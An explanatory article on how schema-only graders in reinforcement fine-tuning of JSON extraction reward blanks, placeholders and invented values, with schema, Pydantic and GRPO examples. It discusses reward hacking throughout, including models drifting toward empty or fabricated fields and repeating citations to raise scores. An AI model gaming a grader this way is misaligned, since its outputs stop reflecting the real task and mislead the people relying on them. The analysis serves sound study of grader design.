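# Graders that check the structure of JSON outputs but not the field values

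## What is a grader for structured output, and who writes it?

Structured output is text that a language model writes for another program to read, most often as JSON, a plain-text format that pairs named keys with values. Companies use it to extract facts from documents, fill in forms, label support tickets and pass arguments to software tools. When a model does such a task poorly, a company can train it further on the company's own data. One way is reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model produces several outputs for each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader is code, or a prompt to a second model, used to assign each output a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1.

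Some graders, called schema-only graders, check only that the output parses (a program can read it as JSON), that the expected keys are present, and that each value has the right type, such as a number for an amount. They don't compare the values with the correct answer, so an object full of blanks can score as high as a correct one.

### The invoice task

Take one line of text: "Bill from Acme Corp, dated 2024-03-15, total $1,250.00 USD". The task is to return four fields, and the correct answer is this object:

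```json
{
  "vendor": "Acme Corp",
  "date": "2024-03-15",
  "amount": 1250.00,
  "currency": "USD"
}
```

The four values are three strings and a number. The model can copy the strings unchanged, but it has to strip the dollar sign and the comma from the amount. A person annotating this invoice would write down the same values, which become the dataset's gold values, the correct answers for this input.

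In theory, tasks like this suit reinforcement fine-tuning well. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide advises customers to check that experts working independently reach the same answers, and two careful bookkeepers would agree about Acme's bill. Microsoft (2026) lists structured data extraction among the good uses of the method because correctness is unambiguous and ordinary code can score it.

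### How the training loop works

The service first takes a prompt from the customer's dataset and samples several responses from the model, with the number configurable. A sample job in AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for Amazon Nova models* samples four responses per prompt and makes two passes through the data.

Next, the grader scores each response. Suppose the four responses to the invoice are the correct object, an object with the wrong date (2024-05-13), an object with an empty string for the vendor, and an object that breaks off before its closing brace. A grader that compares each field with its gold value and averages the results gives them 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0. A grader that checks only the schema gives them 1, 1, 1 and 0.

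The training algorithm then changes the model's weights so that responses with higher scores become more likely and those with lower scores less likely. Amazon's service does this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. GRPO compares each response's score with the average for its group, and the difference is the response's advantage. In the example, the schema-only scores push the model away from broken JSON but give the other three responses the same advantage. The service repeats the cycle until the data runs out or the customer stops the job.

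The update depends on differences between scores, so a model that gets the same score on everything has little to learn from. OpenAI tells customers that the method won't help a model that starts at the minimum or maximum possible score. AWS gives rougher thresholds, suggesting supervised fine-tuning first if rewards are consistently 0 percent and saying that reinforcement fine-tuning may be unnecessary if they are above 95 percent.

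In supervised fine-tuning, the older method, the model learns to reproduce the correct answer. In reinforcement fine-tuning, as Microsoft shows with two sample data rows, that answer moves out of the conversation and into a separate key that the grader can read. The model never sees this gold value, so the value can affect training only through the score, and it has no effect if the grader doesn't use it.

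The customer decides what counts as a good output. The provider supplies the hardware, the sampling and the update rule, but it can't know whether a particular company wants its totals with or without tax. OpenAI describes the grader as encoding whatever the customer cares about, such as accuracy, style or safety. Computer Weekly's *AWS simplifies model customisation* reports Amazon's pitch that customers need no doctorate in machine learning, "only a clear sense of what good results look like for the business". But the customer must also express that sense in code, because the training loop responds only to the code.

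### Who offers this in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never run fine-tuning lost the ability to create jobs on May 7, 2026. Those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. Graders in OpenAI's separate evaluation product had a shutdown date of November 30, 2026.

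The January date may matter little for reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI supports the method only on o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, and a summer 2026 version of the same page listed October 23 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. By November, o4-mini was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the shutdown having gone ahead, but the page has no information about what happened to reinforcement jobs.

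Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building with AI models, uses much the same design. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide lists o4-mini as available to customers generally and GPT-5 as available by invitation only. Microsoft is also phasing out o4-mini. A mid-2026 schedule set the base model's retirement for October 16, 2026, but let existing customers train it until at least April 16, 2027. In *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, Brady (2026) announced that Microsoft had opened a public preview of Programmed Training on November 24. This newer product leaves even more of the work to customers, who write the training loop themselves while Foundry runs the GPUs.

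Amazon's Bedrock service first offered reinforcement fine-tuning for the company's own Nova 2 Lite. It then added two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). In March 2026, SageMaker AI, Amazon's other machine-learning platform, extended its own reinforcement fine-tuning to twelve more open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026).

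OpenAI is phasing out its platform, but Microsoft uses nearly the same grader types, down to the field names, and OpenAI's documentation is still a good description of them.

### Types of grader and what they receive

OpenAI's *Graders* guide describes five types that matter here.

| Type | How it scores | A use on the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| String check | Gives 1 or 0 for an exact match, a mismatch, or text that contains the reference | Currency equals "USD" |
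| Text similarity | Gives a graded score for closeness to a reference, by fuzzy matching or a standard metric such as BLEU | "Acme Corp." earns most of the credit for "Acme Corp" |
| Score model | Prompts a second model to return a number | Judges whether a free-text description of the purchase is accurate |
| Python | Runs the customer's own code | Anything the customer can program |
| Multigrader | Combines the scores of other graders with a formula | Averages the four fields |

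Every OpenAI grader can use two sets of data, `sample` and `item`. `sample` holds the model's output as raw text and, if the customer has set a JSON response format for the job, also as a parsed object. `item` holds the fields of the dataset row, including any gold values the customer put there. Amazon passes similar data, structured differently. In AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, the customer's function receives the whole conversation, ending with the model's answer, plus a metadata block that can contain a reference answer. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* specifies the same format. A grader on Bedrock therefore receives the invoice text whether or not anyone has annotated it.

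Two official OpenAI examples of the multigrader both grade field values. The first is a small extraction task whose output has two fields, a name and an email address. A text-similarity grader compares the name with its reference and tolerates small misspellings, while a string check requires an exact match for the email. The formula averages the two scores, so an output with the wrong email can't score above 0.5. In the second, longer example, from OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, the model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with a verdict and an explanation, each worth half the score. A string check compares the verdict with a reference, and a second model grades the explanation against the policy and a reference text.

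Python graders are the most flexible. The customer supplies a function named `grade` that takes `sample` and `item` and returns a number. If the function raises an exception or returns something that isn't a valid number, OpenAI records a score of 0. Microsoft fails the whole training job if exceptions become too frequent, so it advises customers to catch errors in their own code. Both companies stop the function after two minutes and run it without network access, so it can't look up Acme Corp in a live supplier database. The customer can, however, put the relevant entries into the dataset row beforehand. Amazon runs the customer's function on Lambda, its service for short programs, and lets it call external APIs.

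### A grader in a few lines

OpenAI and Microsoft both preinstall `jsonschema`, a Python library that tests an object against a JSON Schema. JSON Schema is a standard language for stating which keys, types and formats an object must have. With the library in place, a complete schema-only grader for the invoice task looks like this:

```python
import json, jsonschema

SCHEMA = {
    "type": "object",
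    "properties": {
        "vendor": {"type": "string"},
        "date": {"type": "string"},
        "amount": {"type": "number"},
        "currency": {"type": "string"},
    },
    "required": ["vendor", "date", "amount", "currency"],
    "additionalProperties": False,
}

def grade(sample, item):
    try:
        jsonschema.validate(json.loads(sample["output_text"]), SCHEMA)
        return 1.0
    except Exception:
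        return 0.0
```

Most of the grader is the schema, which the customer has probably already written for the program that will consume the output. The function takes `item` as an argument because the platform requires it, but never uses it. An object with three empty strings and an amount of 0 scores 1.0, the same as the correct invoice object.

### Why customers stop at the schema

The main attraction of checking only structure is that nobody has to label anything. AWS's guide suggests starting with 100 to 200 examples. Checking values in the invoice task would therefore require someone who understands invoices to find and type in 400 to 800 gold values, and real invoices have far more than four fields. Providers promote reinforcement fine-tuning partly as a way to avoid this work. The same guide recommends it where good labelled examples are expensive or impractical to collect, and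 AWS lets customers train on logs of their past requests. Those logs contain real invoices, but the stored answers are whatever the model wrote at the time and may never have been checked. A schema can be used with these logs right away because it doesn't need correct answers to compare against.

A schema-only grader is also easier to set up, because it needs no reference values and no rule for when two values match. A grader that compares values needs a matching reference key in every row, and Microsoft warns that a job whose grader points to a missing key will fail silently or score incorrectly. The customer also has to decide whether "Acme Corp." should match "Acme Corp". Amazon's console includes a sample template for "Format validation and constraint checking", next to one for mathematical reasoning that checks answers against ground truth.

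People notice broken JSON more readily than wrong values. A missing brace crashes the program that reads the output, and an engineer gets an error message within seconds. A wrong date can enter the accounts without causing an error and may stay there until a supplier complains about a late payment. It's therefore natural to write a grader that checks for the structural errors already appearing in the log.

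A schema check can be a useful part of a grader, but it makes a poor grader on its own. Microsoft advises customers who mainly need formatting to use prompting, supervised fine-tuning or structured outputs (a setting that has the model answer in a given schema) instead of reinforcement fine-tuning. By that advice, a customer with a schema-only grader is paying for expensive training to fix a problem that cheaper tools handle, while the model earns no reward for reading the right values off the page, which is the part that does call for training.

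### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when training raises a model's score from the grader without improving the work the score was supposed to measure. If some of the model's sampled outputs get a high score by a shortcut, the training update makes that shortcut more common, whether or not the model intends it.

OpenAI, which also uses the name "grader hacking", suggests looking for a model that scores well with the grader but badly with human experts. Microsoft adds that customers can watch during the job for a large gap between the average reward on the training data and on the validation data (examples held back from training). That gap is of little use with a schema-only grader because the same function scores both sets. A model that has drifted into returning empty strings gets full marks on both, so no gap appears.

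## Which wrong outputs does a schema check accept?

The invoice task comes from *Training an LLM to Generate Reliable Structured Output*, a tutorial that Daily Dose of Data Science published in June 2026. The tutorial uses a schema-only grader to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on GPUs from the company Fireworks. The schema is the same as in the grader above. It requires four keys, three with string values and one with a number, and allows no others.

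The scoring is slightly different, because this grader gives half marks to output that parses but breaks the schema. In condensed form:

```python
def score(completion):
    try:
        parsed = json.loads(completion.strip())
    except ValueError:
        return 0.0          # not JSON
    try:
        jsonschema.validate(parsed, SCHEMA)
        return 1.0          # fits the schema
    except jsonschema.ValidationError:
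        return 0.5          # JSON, but breaks the schema
```

Daily Dose of Data Science explains that without the middle score, valid JSON with one wrong type would earn the same 0 as gibberish, and the model would get no signal that it was getting closer.

Like the earlier grader, this one doesn't use the dataset row that Fireworks passes to the customer's reward function. The tutorial's sample rows contain only a prompt anyway.

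### Six outputs, scored by hand

The table shows how this grader scores six possible outputs for the Acme invoice. The last column is value accuracy, the share of fields that match the gold values.

| Output | Score | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The correct object | 1.0 | 4/4 |
| Three empty strings and an amount of 0 | 1.0 | 0/4 |
| "N/A" in the three string fields and an amount of 0 | 1.0 | 0/4 |
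| The whole input line as the vendor, other fields correct | 1.0 | 3/4 |
| Vendor "Global Supplies Ltd" and date "2024-01-01", other fields correct | 1.0 | 2/4 |
| Correct values, but with the amount as the string "1250.00" | 0.5 | 4/4 after conversion to a number |

A grader that checks only structure gives full marks to both placeholders and plausible filler. Placeholders, such as empty strings and "N/A", fill a field without carrying information. Plausible filler, such as "Global Supplies Ltd", is an invented value that looks right for the field but has no support in the input.

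Only the output with the amount as a string loses marks. The penalty is reasonable, because a program that expects a number may crash on a string. But this error is also the easiest to fix, since one line of code turns "1250.00" into a number. An empty form scores twice as much, even though code can't recover the missing vendor from it.

The single character `0` is valid JSON, so it scores 0.5, the same as an object with the four correct values but one of them in the wrong type. The correct object with "Here is the JSON:" in front of it scores 0, because the text as a whole doesn't parse. Daily Dose of Data Science warns of a similar problem with Qwen3, which by default writes out its reasoning before the answer. Unless the customer suppresses that reasoning, every output scores 0.

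The tutorial's stated aim is reliable structure, and its author measures success by the share of outputs that fit the schema, which rose with training. The grader checks that fit, but a customer who wants correct invoices also needs to know what the schema doesn't constrain.

### What each keyword rules out

A JSON Schema consists of keywords, each with a narrow definition. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) defines most of the keywords below for the 2020-12 version of the standard. If a schema doesn't name a version, Python's jsonschema library uses the latest released one, according to its *Schema Validation* page.

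| Keyword | What it demands | A wrong value that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| `required` | The listed keys are present | An empty string as the vendor |
| `type` | The value has a given type, or one of several | An amount of 0 or -7 |
| `enum` | The value equals one item on a list | "EUR" on a bill in dollars |
| `const` | The value equals one fixed value | "USD" on a bill in euros |
| `pattern` | The string matches a regular expression (a text pattern) | Another date in the same layout |
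| `minLength` | The string has at least so many characters | "N/A", if the minimum is 3 or less |
| `minimum` | The number is no lower than a limit | An amount of 1 |
| `additionalProperties: false` | No unlisted keys appear | Anything at all under the listed keys |

The `required` keyword checks only that a key is present, not that its value is filled in, so `"vendor": ""` satisfies it. Omitting the keyword is worse, because the type rules apply only to keys that appear in the output. A schema that describes all four fields but doesn't require any of them accepts `{}`.

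The `type` keyword accepts many wrong values. A string can be empty or contain the whole invoice, and the standard sets no bounds on numbers. The keyword also takes a list, so `["string", "null"]` lets a field hold either a string or null. A customer needs this for the date field if some invoices have no date, but the check then also accepts null for invoices that do have one.

Setting `minLength` to 1 catches empty strings, but a single space still passes. Higher limits can reject names just for being short. An example schema in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires at least ten characters for a name, so it rejects "John Doe", which has eight, but would accept "Jonathan Doe". On the invoice task, the same limit would reject "Acme Corp", which has nine characters, and accept "Global Supplies Ltd".

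With `pattern` the trap is that a match anywhere in the string counts. Suppose the customer asks for four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits:

```json
"date": {"type": "string", "pattern": "[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}"}
```

A model can copy the entire invoice line into the date field and pass, since the line contains "2024-03-15". The customer can make the pattern cover the whole string by putting `^` at the start and `$` at the end, but the pattern will still accept "2024-99-99".

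`enum` is the strongest of these keywords for fields with few possible values. It requires an exact match, so a list of currency codes rules out "", "N/A", "dollars" and even "usd". But a model that picks one of three listed codes without reading the invoice always passes, and it will often be right by luck if most of the company's suppliers bill in dollars.

### Dates and the `format` keyword

By default, a schema check doesn't reject a value for not being a real date, even if the field specifies `"format": "date"`. Wright and colleagues allow validators to check formats but require the check to be off unless the user turns it on.

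Under draft-07, an earlier version of JSON Schema, validators that supported formats checked them by default, but inconsistently. JSON Schema's *2019-09 Release Notes* (2019) describe this as an endless source of surprises for people writing schemas. The project therefore switched the check off by default, and it recommends that applications test the meaning of values in their own code.

Python's jsonschema library had left formats unchecked even before the change. The maintainers use a date field as their example in jsonschema's *Frequently Asked Questions*, under the question of why invalid values seem to pass. A plain call to `validate`, as in the tutorial's grader, accepts all of these as dates, with or without the `format` keyword:

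- "" and "N/A"
- "yesterday"
- "2024-02-30", a day that doesn't exist

To turn the check on, the customer passes a format checker along with the schema:

```python
jsonschema.validate(
    parsed, SCHEMA,
    format_checker=jsonschema.Draft202012Validator.FORMAT_CHECKER,
)
```

All four strings then fail. Some other formats, such as `date-time`, also need an extra package. If that package is missing, jsonschema accepts any value for that format without an error. Running one bad value through the grader shows whether the check is working.

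Even with format checking on, a schema check accepts "2024-01-01" as the date of the Acme invoice, which is dated March 15, 2024, because it accepts any real date written as YYYY-MM-DD. It rejects "March 15, 2024", the correct date, because the format is wrong.

### Optional fields and defaults in Pydantic

Many Python developers use the Pydantic library to describe an object as a Python class instead of writing a JSON Schema by hand. A grader can then test whether the model's output fits the class.

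If a Pydantic field has a default value, an output can omit the field and still be valid. In an example from Pydantic's *Fields* documentation, a user's name defaults to "John Doe" and their age to 20. An empty object is therefore a valid user, and Pydantic fills in both defaults.

An invoice class with a default for every field behaves the same way:

```python
class Invoice(BaseModel):
    vendor: str = ""
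    date: str | None = None
    amount: float = 0.0
    currency: str = "USD"

Invoice.model_validate_json("{}")   # succeeds
```

Defaults like these make sense in an application that has to handle incomplete data, but in a grader that gives 1 for successful validation, they let an empty object (`{}`) get full marks.

Adding a value check afterwards may not fully fix this. If the check reads the validated object for the Acme invoice, the currency field contains "USD", which matches the gold value, so the model gets credit for a currency it never wrote. Comparing the gold values with the raw JSON avoids this mistake.

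Pydantic ignores unknown keys unless the developer forbids them, so an output with the wrong keys can pass. For example, `{"supplier": "Acme Corp", "total": 1250}` has the right values under the wrong keys. Pydantic drops the values, fills in the four defaults and reports success.

In version 2 of Pydantic, a field declared as `Optional[str]` may be null but must be present. The output can omit the field only if it is declared as `Optional[str] = None`. Version 1 gave every `Optional` field a default of null. A class with only `Optional[str]` fields therefore accepts `{}` under version 1 and rejects it under version 2.

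Pydantic is also more lenient than jsonschema about types. It converts values by default, and its *Conversion Table* lists plain numeric strings among the inputs it can convert to numbers. The correct invoice with its amount as "1250.00" therefore passes in Pydantic but gets half marks from the tutorial's grader. "$1,250.00" fails in both, because jsonschema rejects any string in a number field and Pydantic can't convert a string with a dollar sign and a comma.

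For a field of type `date`, Pydantic checks that a string is a real date, but it also accepts whole numbers and reads them as time elapsed since the start of 1970. It therefore accepts a placeholder of 0 as January 1, 1970. Strict mode turns this conversion off.

Exporting the class as a JSON Schema can also lose checks. The export leaves fields with defaults out of the `required` list and turns a `date` field into a string with `"format": "date"`, which jsonschema doesn't enforce by default. In a hand-written schema, giving a required key a `default` doesn't weaken the check, because jsonschema doesn't fill in missing values and an output without the key still fails.

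### How far a tighter schema helps

A customer can close several of these gaps without labelling a single invoice. The following definitions could replace the four in the tutorial's schema:

```python
"vendor":   {"type": "string", "minLength": 2, "maxLength": 40},
"date":     {"type": "string",
             "pattern": "^20[0-9]{2}-(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])$"},
"amount":   {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0},
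"currency": {"enum": ["USD", "EUR", "GBP"]},
```

The empty form now breaks all four rules. The "N/A" form breaks three, since "N/A" is long enough to pass as a vendor. The copied input line exceeds the 40-character limit for a vendor. All three outputs drop from 1.0 to 0.5, the same score as the output with correct values but a string for the amount. The object with the invented vendor and date still scores 1.0.

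These rules are worth having because they remove the reward for leaving the form blank, but they also reject some correct answers. Some companies have names longer than 40 characters, credit notes have negative totals, and a Swiss supplier may bill in francs. On such an invoice, a model that reads the page correctly gets half marks, while one that invents a short name or writes "EUR" gets full marks. The customer can loosen each rule after looking at real invoices, but the looser rule will also accept some wrong values that the stricter one rejected.

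Some fixed object will satisfy the rules, however carefully the customer tunes them. Here, that object could have the vendor "AA", the date "2024-01-01", the amount 1 and the currency "USD". A model that always returned this object would score 1.0 on every invoice.

### Why a fixed schema can't verify extraction

The other sample invoice in the tutorial is from TechSupplies Inc, dated January 8, 2024, for 340 euros. Its correct answer is this object:

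```json
{
  "vendor": "TechSupplies Inc",
  "date": "2024-01-08",
  "amount": 340,
  "currency": "EUR"
}
```

The schema has to accept the TechSupplies object because it is the right answer for the TechSupplies invoice. But the grader uses the same schema for both invoices, so it also accepts the object as an answer to the Acme invoice, where all four values are wrong. Adding keywords to the schema can't fix this, because any rule that rejects the object for the Acme invoice would also reject it for the TechSupplies invoice.

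A schema-only grader gives a model's output *y* a score *s*(*y*) that doesn't depend on the invoice *x*. If it gives full marks to the correct object *g*(*x*) for every invoice, then *s*(*g*(*x*₁)) = *s*(*g*(*x*₂)) = 1 for any two invoices *x*₁ and *x*₂. The grader therefore gives full marks to a model that answers the first invoice with the correct object for the second.

The tutorial's training set has 200 prompts. If each prompt has a different correct answer, any schema that accepts all 200 answers also accepts at least 199 wrong answers to each prompt.

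Any check that looks only at the output can accept wrong values, whether or not it uses JSON Schema. For example, Python code could confirm that the line items on an invoice add up to the total. That would catch many misread numbers, but a model could still pass by inventing line items that add up.

JSON Schema has this limit by design. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft of the new version that the Internet Engineering Task Force is working on, requires a validation keyword to accept or reject based only on the schema and the "input", meaning the JSON under test, not the document that the JSON describes. According to the draft, a separate scheme could consult outside data, but that scheme is not part of the standard. The draft isn't ready for use yet, but this rule describes how the keywords above already work.

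A schema that changes with the input can check whether a field's value is correct. Lu and colleagues, who built a benchmark of about 40,000 schemas, use such schemas in some of their tasks. In one example, a field's description asks the model to encode the phrase "penguin dog cat" in base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. For fields with special instructions like this, the researchers add a `const` or `pattern` to the schema so that the validator tests the value itself. They also include mathematics and general-knowledge questions with known answers, to go beyond what they call "trivial schema checkings".

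For invoices, the equivalent is a separate schema for each row of the dataset, with `"date": {"const": "2024-03-15"}` in Acme's schema. This compares the output's date with the gold value, using JSON Schema's notation. Somebody has to read the invoice first to supply that value.

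## What does training do when field values earn nothing?

A schema-only grader gives one score to the whole output, so training can change a field's value only through that score.

### One group of four

GRPO takes the difference between an output's score and its group's average, then divides it by the standard deviation (std), which measures how widely the group's scores spread. With *r* for the scores, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the formula for the advantage as:

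*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Suppose the model answers the Acme invoice four times, and the tutorial's 0/0.5/1 grader gives the answers a mean score of 0.625 with a standard deviation of about 0.415.

| Output | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence of prose | 0 | −0.625 | −1.51 |
| Correct values, but the amount as a string | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.30 |
| Three empty strings and an amount of 0 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.90 |
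| The correct object | 1 | +0.375 | +0.90 |

Training reinforces the empty object and the correct object equally. If the grader instead scored the share of correct fields and counted the string amount as an error, the four outputs would score 0, 0.75, 0 and 1. The empty object's advantage would fall to −0.98, and the advantage of the output with the string amount would rise to +0.70.

GRPO applies an output's advantage to all of its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. Training therefore makes the whole answer with the string amount less likely, including the vendor and date that the model read correctly. In this group, "Acme Corp" gets +0.90 from one answer and −0.30 from another, while the empty vendor gets only the +0.90. The difference favours the empty vendor by chance. If the answer with the string amount had been an empty form with "0" in quotation marks,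 the difference would have favoured "Acme Corp".

A schema-only reward neither directly favors nor penalizes empty values, so training shifts field values toward whatever happens to correlate with valid JSON.

The half mark also gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose three answers fit the schema and the fourth has the correct values but gives the amount as a string. The fourth answer's advantage is −1.73 whether the grader gives it half a mark or 0, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between its score and the others. The half mark makes a difference only when the group also contains an answer that scores 0.

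### Values that break the JSON more often

Some values are more likely than others to make the output invalid. Suppose each token has an independent 0.002 chance of doing so. An output of 40 tokens is then valid 92% of the time (0.998⁴⁰), and one of 200 tokens is valid 67% of the time. If the model writes both long and short values, the short ones score better on average, so training favours them.

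This is an illustrative model, not a measurement. It assumes that every token carries the same risk, that errors are independent, and that long and short outputs differ only in length. Real errors are more likely at particular characters. Still, there is evidence for the general pattern from RNA design, which also has strict rules for outputs. *Designing RNAs with Language Models* (2026) reports that a small model wrote sharply more invalid sequences as the targets got longer, unless the software restricted its choices.

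The effect would be small on the invoice task. If the correct object takes 40 tokens and the empty form takes 25, their survival rates are 92% and 95%. The gap would be larger for a free-text description or a long table of purchases.

A model can pass the grader more often by making fewer errors per token or by writing fewer tokens, and the grader rewards both. If the error rate falls to 0.0002 per token, a 40-token output passes 99% of the time and a 200-token output passes 96% of the time, so most of the advantage of brevity disappears. The pressure to shorten values is therefore strongest early in training, or for a model that starts out poor at JSON.

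Length isn't the only source of risk:

- A vendor named Miller "Mill" Tools has quotation marks in its name, and JSON requires a backslash before each of them. Dropping the nickname avoids the problem but gives the wrong name.
- Copying the amount as 1,250.00 without quotation marks breaks the JSON, because the comma ends the number. The correct fix is 1250.00, but a model that stops at 1 gets the same score.
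- In a list of line items, every item adds brackets, quotation marks and commas. Leaving items out reduces the number of places for an error and the risk of reaching the output limit before the closing brace.

The correlations can also make field values more accurate. If the answers that open with a sentence of prose are also the ones with values misread from the invoice, training against the prose will remove some of those errors.

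### Length bias in the update

The standard GRPO update can favour a short output over a long one even when both are equally likely to be valid. Liu and colleagues trace this to the algorithm dividing each output's contribution by its length. As a result, shorter outputs get a larger update per token when the advantage is positive, and longer outputs get a smaller penalty per token when it is negative.

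In the group of four, the empty object and the correct object both have an advantage of +0.90. If the empty object takes 25 tokens and the correct one takes 40, the update per token is 1.6 times as large for the empty object. This directly favors shorter values, even if longer values carry no risk of breaking the JSON.

The size of the effect is less certain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, because the contributions of good and bad outputs roughly balance at each step, but that it is more pronounced in GSPO, a variant that weights whole sequences instead of single tokens. Most of this research concerns mathematics problems, where the usual complaint is that wrong answers get longer. If a reasoning model writes 500 tokens before its JSON, the two outputs have 525 and 540 tokens instead of 25 and 40, and the ratio of their lengths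 falls from 1.6 to 1.03.

Liu and colleagues propose a fix called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that another fix, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token has the same weight. OpenAI describes its own update only as a policy gradient, the general family that includes all these methods, so it is unclear whether OpenAI uses either division.

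Neither fix makes the grader see values. Dr. GRPO gives the empty and the correct object +0.375 each.

### When every output is valid

If all four outputs fit the schema, they all score 1. The mean is 1, every output's distance from it is 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. The formula would divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator or set the advantage to zero.

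Groups in which every output is valid become more common as training succeeds. If 90% of the model's outputs are valid, about 66% of groups of four are entirely valid. At 99%, the share is 96%. The customer keeps paying for samples that have almost no effect on the model, even if half the dates are wrong.

Training can also stall when every output fails. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on Python programming tasks with groups of four and found that 74% of the groups had zero advantage. The model was stuck because its programs failed the tests. With a schema-only grader, training stalls because every output gets full marks.

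The few mixed groups that remain still have a strong effect, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups that are almost unanimous. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, 17% of GRPO's total update came from prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90%, a larger share than with Dr. GRPO. So late in schema-only training, the occasional broken output largely determines what the model learns. If those failures come mostly from long vendor names, the remaining updates push the model away from long vendor names.

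Constrained decoding restricts the model's next tokens so that the output must fit the schema, which produces saturation from the first step. OpenAI lets customers attach a strict JSON schema to a reinforcement fine-tuning job. If the service enforces the whole schema during sampling, a grader that checks the same schema gives every finished output full marks. The only outputs that still fail are those that hit the length limit before the closing brace, and these failures train the model to write less.

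Training under constrained decoding therefore needs a reward other than the structure check. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (*GrammarRL*, 2026) trained Llama models with constrained decoding and no labelled answers. Their first reward measured how probable the output was under a frozen copy of the model, given the input. Their second measured how well that copy could reconstruct the input from the output.

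One task was to fill a JSON object with the people, organisations, locations and other names in a sentence. With only the first reward, the 1-billion-parameter model left empty 23.71% of the fields that should have had a value, compared with 8.56% before training. With only the second reward, the share fell to 2.12%. Empty strings were valid throughout, so the difference came entirely from the reward for content. Despite leaving fewer blanks, the model trained with only the second reward had a lower overall accuracy score than the one trained with only the first. The best result came from a mixture weighted towards the first.

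### Small bonuses become large

Customers may add other terms to a schema-only grader, such as a small bonus for brevity. The bonus hardly matters while many outputs are still invalid, but once all of them are valid, it is the only reason their scores differ.

Suppose all four outputs fit the schema, and the empty object alone earns a brevity bonus of 0.01. The scores are 1.01, 1, 1 and 1. After division by the standard deviation, the empty object has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58. The 0.01 bonus pushes the model towards blanks almost twice as hard as the full mark did in the first group. *EFRame* (2025) describes this problem for rewards that combine accuracy with length or format, and uses plain 0-or-1 rewards where possible.

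Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, handle the problem by switching such terms off. One of their rewards scores JSON on the same 0/0.5/1 scale as the tutorial's grader, but they always use it alongside rewards for legal accuracy. They activate one side reward at a time and regularly test the model on held-out cases. When the best test score stops improving, they switch off that side reward and restore the best saved version of the model. Once all the side rewards are off, training continues on accuracy alone, whereas a schema-only grader would have no reward left to train on.

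They also tested leaving a side reward on alongside the accuracy rewards. This reward measured the share of cited statutes that were real. Its average rose from 0.542 to 0.934, while the score for applying the right law barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669. The model had learned to repeat real citations, and the average number of citations per answer rose from 3.18 to 12.46.

### A model that settled on one template

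*RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, August 2025) documents a collapse under a different kind of reward. Krishnan and Evans trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to write social media posts about news articles. The reward was a post's similarity to past posts that had drawn many likes, replies and reposts, minus penalties for faults such as repetition and echoing the prompt.

The first run lasted 347 steps, with eight responses per batch:

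| Steps | Responses | Rewards in a sample batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0–80 | Varied | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| 80–100 | Increasingly similar | 0.35 to 0.38 |
| After 100 | All eight identical | All equal |

The final template was the article's headline, followed by "URL:" and the link. Krishnan and Evans explain that the template avoided the penalties, and that identical responses produced no further updates, which made it a safe outcome for the optimisation process. The first reason is more convincing, because a zero update can't move a model towards a template, though it can keep the model there after the penalties have pushed it to that point.

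They then added a penalty for responses that were too similar to each other, and the model began to repeat phrases within a single response instead.

This was one run of a small model, and its reward did depend on content. A schema-only grader has no penalties that would drive a model away from informative values, so the model is probably less likely to settle on a template. If it did, though, it would be just as stuck, and it would also have full marks, so no other output could score higher.

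On the invoice task, the warning sign is the same answer to different invoices. Four identical answers to the Acme invoice may all be correct, and ideally they would be.

### What holds the values in place

The grader does nothing to keep the values correct, but a model that can already read invoices will usually put "Acme Corp" in the vendor field, and GRPO can directly reinforce only outputs that the model produces. If the model returns an empty form 1% of the time, about 4% of groups of four will contain one, or about eight groups in a pass through the tutorial's 200 prompts. GRPO can reinforce the empty form only in groups where another output scores lower.

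The starting habits can also strengthen themselves. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simplified model that chooses between whole outcomes. They showed that the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes, *i* and *j*, changes at this rate:

d/d*t* log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

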